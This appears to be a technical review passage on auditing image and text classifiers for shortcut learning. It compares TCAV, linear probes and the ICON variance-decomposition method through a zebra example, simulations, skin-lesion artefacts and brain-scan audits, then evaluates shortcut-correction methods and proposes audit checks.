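A planted tag is easier to test than most natural concepts. It looks much the same in every picture and the tester can add it to any of them, so the examples with and without it need not differ in any other way. Natural concepts usually come with other features, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that these other features alone can be enough to recognise a concept fairly well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if the labels for a shortcut correlate with the features that should decide the class, the estimated direction will combine the shortcut with those features. Testers working with natural concepts should therefore choose examples with and without the concept from the same class.

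Good results with one planted concept may not apply to another. TCAV failed to detect the blur although the networks clearly relied on it, and RCAV did much better on altered contrast than on altered textures. Results also depend on how strongly a network relies on the concept. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks with spurious scores above 0.85 to networks with scores below 0.1, but a network that has learned a natural shortcut may well score in between.

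Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but that success on pasted objects does not guarantee success on real images. This is reasonable if the easy test is fair. TCAV's failure in the coloured-block experiment is weaker evidence that it would fail harder tests, because the experiment depended on magnitudes that the TCAV score does not measure.

Natural shortcuts can also provide test cases. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, looks for examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If "refund" mostly appears in negative reviews, for instance, the tester would check whether the classifier calls positive reviews negative more often when they contain that word. Texts with and without a cue can differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to select cues for later tests with edited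 texts.

For images, a stronger test could combine natural concepts with controlled training data. The tester would take photographs labelled for a concept, such as whether a dog is wearing a collar, and select training sets in which one breed wears collars at five different rates. The tester would train five networks at each rate, 25 in all, then measure each network's reliance on collars by adding and removing them in new photographs, with an irrelevant edit of similar size as a control.

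Comparing networks trained at the same rate would be most informative. They would have seen the same photographs but could rely on collars to different degrees because of their different random starting weights. A score that only reflected how often collars and breeds occurred together could not rank these networks correctly. If their measured reliance barely differed, the comparison would be uninformative, and the tester would need more varied training procedures.

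## Separating concepts a model uses from concepts that only correlate

A concept can get a perfect TCAV score even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer has two activations. One is 1 for pictures with stripes and 0 for all others, and the other is 1 for pictures with grass and 0 for all others. The "zebra" logit is twice the stripes activation, so it doesn't depend on the grass activation.

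A tester collects pictures with and without grass. Many of the grass pictures show zebras, so stripes appear in 85% of them and in 10% of the others. The average activations are (0.85, 1) with grass and (0.10, 0) without it. The difference between these averages is (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to unit length. The gradient is (2, 0) for every input, so the sensitivity to "grass" is always $2\times0.6=1.2$ and the TCAV score is 1.0.

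The usual checks don't reveal the error. The direction separates pictures with and without grass perfectly, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. With 50 pictures in each set, the 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, so almost every rerun gives a score of 1.0. But removing the grass from a zebra picture changes the activations from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the logit stays at 2. A finite step in the activations also gives the wrong answer if it follows the same direction, because adding the whole difference of means raises the logit by 1.5, entirely through the stripes.

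### Balancing the examples

If both sets contain the same number of striped pictures, the stripes cancel, so the direction becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity is zero. The numbers have to match exactly. If stripes merely have the same 50% chance of appearing in each picture, the two sets will differ slightly by luck, and the score will be 1 in some reruns and 0 in others, so rerunning the test at least reveals the problem. Reducing the imbalance is not enough either. With stripes in 30% of one set and 20% of the other, the sensitivity falls to about 0.2, but the TCAV score is still 1.0.

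When the tester cannot find enough unstriped pictures with grass, they can weight the pictures instead of selecting them. If 85 of 100 grass pictures have stripes, giving each striped picture a weight of 0.59 and each unstriped one a weight of 3.33 makes the two groups count equally. The weighted average is then about as precise as an average of 51 equally weighted pictures.

Both remedies require labels for stripes, so they only work for concepts the tester has thought of. Taking all the examples from one class helps with some concepts the tester has missed. If every picture shows a zebra, stripes appear both in the examples with the tested concept and in those without it, so they cancel out without anyone labelling them.

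### When a linear classifier avoids the error

In this example, a support vector machine would do better than the difference of means. The pictures fall on four points, and the widest gap between grass and no grass runs along the grass activation alone, so the support vector machine would give the correct direction, (0, 1).

This depends on how clearly the layer represents grass. Suppose the grass activation also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. With equally large sets and many examples, logistic regression settles on the weights

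$$w=\left(\log\frac{0.85\times0.90}{0.15\times0.10},\ \frac{1}{s^2}\right)=\left(3.93,\ \frac{1}{s^2}\right).$$

The first weight is positive because stripes are extra evidence of grass. The sensitivity at unit length is 0.31 when $s=0.2$, which is much better than 1.2, but 1.40 when $s=0.5$, which is worse than 1.2. The two estimators have the same error at about $s=0.44$. The TCAV score is 1.0 in all these cases.

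The difference of means is still the better choice when the variation is unrelated to the concept, like brightness in the earlier example. Stripes are correlated with grass in these pictures, so they don't average out, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated directions to future work. *From Isolation to Entanglement* found in experiments on language models that linear classifiers identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5, and less well after that. The correlation between grass and stripes here is 0.75. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that the same problem occurs with photographs, using classifiers trained on what accompanies a concept.

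### How ICON divides up a layer

A tester with labels for several concepts can analyse them together. In August 2026, Rane and colleagues proposed doing this with ICON, which stands for Independent Canonical Concepts. For each layer, ICON estimates how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome (the label that the network predicts). It works as follows:

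1. Record the layer's activations for the audit set in a matrix $H$, and the labels for all concepts and the outcome in a matrix $C$. Scale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of activations, $Hu$, and a weighted sum of labels, $Cv$, with the largest possible covariance, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. This is the method of partial least squares.
3. Subtract what these sums account for from $H$ and $C$, and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two matrices.
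4. For each pair, rank the labels by their squared weights in $v$. The top label gets all the variance in $Hu$ that it can explain. Each later label gets only what it adds.
5. Add up each label's variance over all pairs and divide by the total variance of the layer.

The results, $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$, and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ add up to one:

$$\sum_k\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1.$$

A large unexplained share means that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the layer encodes some concepts in a way a linear method can't capture.

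In the zebra example, grass alone would explain 56% of the logit's variance because it correlates with stripes. ICON ranks stripes first because they have the larger weight. Stripes explain all of the variance, so ICON assigns 0% to grass. If the labels didn't include stripes, ICON would assign 56% to grass unless the outcome ranked above it.

### The simulation

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods on simulated pictures. They trained 90 small networks, using six sets of causal links, five network sizes and three random starts. Of the 100 concepts, 15 affected the pictures, and two of these also affected the outcome, so a network could learn them as shortcuts. Another 60 concepts had no effect on the pictures but correlated with one of the 15, at strengths from 0.2 to 0.6. The remaining 25 neither affected the pictures nor correlated with any of the 15.

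Each method received 500 pictures and labels for 30 of the concepts. The truth was the share of a layer's variance that an intervention on each concept accounts for. After scaling the true and estimated shares to add up to one, the error was

$$\frac12\sum_k\bigl|\text{true share}_k-\text{estimated share}_k\bigr|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
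|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept's regression alone) |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

Partial $R^2$ is the variance that a regression on all the concepts no longer explains when one of them is left out. At the logit, it was slightly better than ICON. At the inner layers, ICON's advantage came mainly from giving little importance to irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a real concept rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe gave them 8–12 times as much importance as before, and ICON at most 1.2 times as much. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to match it one layer before the logit.

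The choice of ground truth favours methods that measure variance. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, probe and TCAV scores are on different scales, which accounts for part of the error of both methods. As explained earlier, variance shares approximate reliance only at the logit, where ICON had no advantage.

The simulation also favors ICON's ranking rule. Each irrelevant concept correlates with only one real concept, so the real one should rank higher whenever both are on the list. Suppose instead that a logit is the sum of two independent concepts, a ruler and a skin marker, and that reddish skin has no effect but correlates 0.6 with each. If all three have unit variance, the logit's covariance is 1.2 with redness and 1 with each real concept. Redness therefore ranks first and is credited with $1.2^2/2=72\%$ of the variance, although its partial $R^2$ given the two real concepts would be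 zero.

### Planted artefacts in skin photographs

The skin-cancer experiment used ten VGG16 networks whose training data had a microscope lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. It used the same audit set for all ten, with a lens in 10% of the melanoma pictures. The importance ICON assigned to the lens at the logits rose from about 0 to 43% as the share of melanoma pictures with a lens in the training data increased.

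The 43% is a share of the variance that nine artefacts and nine classes explain together, not of the total variance. In the network trained with lenses in 40% of the melanoma pictures, the artefacts and classes left 42% of the variance at the logits unexplained. Before this rescaling, the probe scores and the TCAV scores based on differences of means also rose with exposure, but mostly between 0% and 10%. ICON was more useful for distinguishing moderate from strong exposure.

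Rane and colleagues then used two negative controls, each testing a concept absent from the network's training data. In the first, they audited the clean network while raising the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit set from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's importance for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's rose to as much as 12%. In the second, they added timestamps to some of the pictures with a lens and audited a network that had learned the lens but was trained without timestamps. ICON's importance for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while TCAV's was about 9% with differences of means and between 0.5% and 11% with a linear classifier.

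The probe's false alarms show why testers should not use decoding accuracy to measure a model's reliance on a concept. The evidence against TCAV is weaker because the comparison used the last two layers, where almost any direction gives a score near 0 or 1. The comparison also rescaled each score to its distance from 0.5, which makes even a tiny sensitivity look like maximum importance.

### Brain scans with no known answer

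Rane and colleagues next audited two networks for brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. They used 30 concepts, such as sex, income and scanner settings.

One network distinguished frequent binge drinkers from people who said they never binge drink with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed about 40% of the network's output variance to sex and almost no additional variance to binge drinking. A probe also ranked sex highly, along with several health-related concepts. When Rane and colleagues then trained a network on a sample in which sex did not predict the outcome, its accuracy was 53.3%.

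A simple calculation supports their conclusion. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of people who binge drink and people who never do, guessing from sex alone would be right about $(1+0.23)/2=61.5\%$ of the time, and the network did no better. The 53.3% is slightly more than two standard errors above chance for about 1,200 people, so the scans may still contain a weak sign of binge drinking.

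The other network predicted age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the network's output variance to age and under 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment, sex and income. To find out which method was right, Rane and colleagues ran two further tests on the five concepts each method ranked highest, which made eight distinct concepts in all.

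One test compared the network's error on people selected so that a concept no longer correlated with age with its error on a matched group where the correlation remained. This was possible for six concepts. The average error changed by at most 0.069 years, and no change was significant.

The other test asked whether the prediction still correlated with a concept after removing everything that age and the other seven concepts could predict about either:

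| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | <0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.001 | 0.007 | <0.001 |
| Position of scanner table | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.44 |
| Employment | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.15 |

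The three significant concepts are the three that ICON ranks highest after age. This match is less exact than it looks, because blood pressure narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.00625 and ICON's shares for these concepts are almost the same. The tests agree better on the main point, that the probe's top concepts, employment and sex, have no detectable influence beyond age.

The 77% for age is less informative. An accurate prediction of age must correlate with age, whatever the network uses to make it. If the network used an unlabelled shortcut that closely tracked age, ICON would attribute most of the shortcut's effect to age, and the unexplained share would do little to reveal the shortcut.

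### Variance is not effect

A network's output can depend heavily on a feature that explains little of a layer's variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that classifies inputs by two features, one easy to compute and the other hard. The last layer has the same task for both, but in the layer before it, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. If both features affect the output equally, the network can compensate with output weights about three times as large for the hard feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes a feature's contribution to the output from the variance it explains, which is what ICON measures.

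Even at the logit, a concept's share of the variance depends on how common the concept is in the audit set as well as on the size of its effect, so a rare but dangerous shortcut can look unimportant. Suppose a lens always adds 4 to the melanoma logit and everything else contributes a variance of 4. If the lens is in 2% of the pictures, it contributes $4^2\times0.02\times0.98=0.31$, or 7% of the total. If it is in half of them, it contributes 4, or 50%.

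The rule for shared variance can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a logit is $A+0.95B$, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and the same variance. Changing either concept by one unit has nearly the same effect on the logit, but ICON gives 91% to $A$ and 9% to $B$. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms, which makes sense when the tester only wants a short list of concepts the model may use. But the rule is a poor basis for concluding that a model doesn't use a concept that correlates strongly with a higher-ranked one.

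Linear methods can entirely miss a concept that a network uses. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, describe a class that requires exactly one of two concepts. If the concepts are independent and each appears in half the pictures, neither correlates with the class. At the logit of an accurate network, ICON would assign 0% to both concepts and attribute the output to the class label instead, although changing either concept always changes the class. They instead try to detect each concept with a copy of the network's later layers, retrained for that purpose. If this copy cannot detect the concept, they conclude that the later layers can't be using it. This conclusion is reasonable if the retraining works well, but retraining often needs more examples than a linear probe does.

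### What gradients and interventions add

Rane and colleagues criticise probes and TCAV together for asking whether a concept can be decoded. This is accurate for probes, but TCAV also uses the gradient, which measures how the later layers respond. In the zebra example, the gradient was right and the direction was wrong. With balanced examples, the methods give these results:

| Measure | Grass | Stripes |
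|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity along the difference of means | 0 | 2 |
| ICON at the inner layer | 50% | 50% |
| ICON at the logit | 0% | 100% |

At the inner layer, ICON attributes half the variance to a concept that the network ignores. To avoid this kind of error, Rane and colleagues recommend tracking each concept through the layers. If a concept disappears before the output, the network encoded it without using it. This inference is sound when the concept disappears completely, because the output depends only on the last layer's activations. If the concept still accounts for a small share of the variance there, the network may or may not use it.

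Changing the concept in the input avoids both problems, since it needs neither a direction nor a division of variance. The causal concept effect, described earlier, measures the average result of this change. But many concepts are hard to change convincingly. Nobody can edit a brain scan to change only the person's sex or income, so for such concepts, ICON followed by independent tests may be the best available approach. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend testing the concepts it finds.

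### Finding and correcting shortcuts

Correcting a shortcut can also test the diagnosis. If removing the network's response to a concept improves its answers where the concept is misleading, the network probably relied on it. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, compared five correction methods on ResNet18 networks:

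- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, where a group is a combination of class and shortcut.
- Group DRO trains the network further, giving more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC moves all activations to the same position along the shortcut's direction.
- RR-ClArC trains further with a penalty on sensitivity along that direction.
- CFKD edits pictures until the network changes its answer. An expert judges whether the class really changed, and pictures whose class did not change go into the training data with their original label.

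Most training sets had only 800 pictures. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of them, leaving eight exceptions per class. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four groups, for five of the nine tests:

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
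| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colours (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine tests, but its expert was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which would be hard to obtain in practice. P-ClArC improved every network, which suggests that even a direction estimated from a few exceptions can capture part of a shortcut. Both ClArC methods involved further training, so repeating the procedure with a random direction would show how much of the gain came from the concept direction.

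Four of the methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these pictures with SpRAy, which groups pictures by the similarity of their saliency maps. It produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and usually after a person had inspected the groups. The labels were almost perfect for background brightness, but for the watermark, only 20% of the pictures in one of the small groups had the right label. SpRAy also picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class of the tissue images, and often the background colour in the hair pictures. The study didn't test whether these were further shortcuts or only correlates.

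Choosing the best corrected network was just as difficult. The validation sets usually had two pictures in each minority group, so one more correct answer in one of these groups raised the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. For RR-ClArC on the watermark task with SpRAy's labels, choosing by this average gave a network with 57.0% accuracy on new pictures, although another candidate was about as accurate as the network obtained with correct labels (68.7%). A tester can therefore have a good concept direction and still conclude from a failed correction that the diagnosis was wrong.

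### Checks for an audit

The tester should use a balanced audit set that includes every combination of the class, the suspected concept and any other labelled concept that accompanies the suspected one. When the concepts are uncorrelated, there is no shared variance to allocate, so ICON and partial $R^2$ should agree apart from sampling error. If a combination doesn't exist, such as zebras without stripes, the tester has to create it by editing or accept that the audit set cannot separate the two concepts.

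The tester can paste an object the network never saw in training, such as a timestamp, into the audit pictures so that it appears with the class as often as the suspected shortcut does. The object's score shows how large a false alarm the method produces. Several such objects are better than one, because with 19 comparable controls, a concept the network ignores has only about a one in twenty chance of scoring highest. The tester should also compare the logits before and after pasting, since an unfamiliar object can still affect the network's output.

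A tester with the resources to train several networks can use graded exposure, as Rane and colleagues did. This means training networks on data that contain the artefact at different rates, then auditing them all on the same pictures. If the pictures changed between audits, the tester couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the test data. The tester also needs several networks at each rate to measure how much the score varies by chance.

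The tester can train a new network on a dataset of the same size in which the concept no longer predicts the class. A large fall in accuracy, as with binge drinking, suggests that the original accuracy depended on the concept. If accuracy stays the same, the task did not require the concept, but the original network may still have used it. Ruling that out requires testing the original network on edited or balanced inputs.
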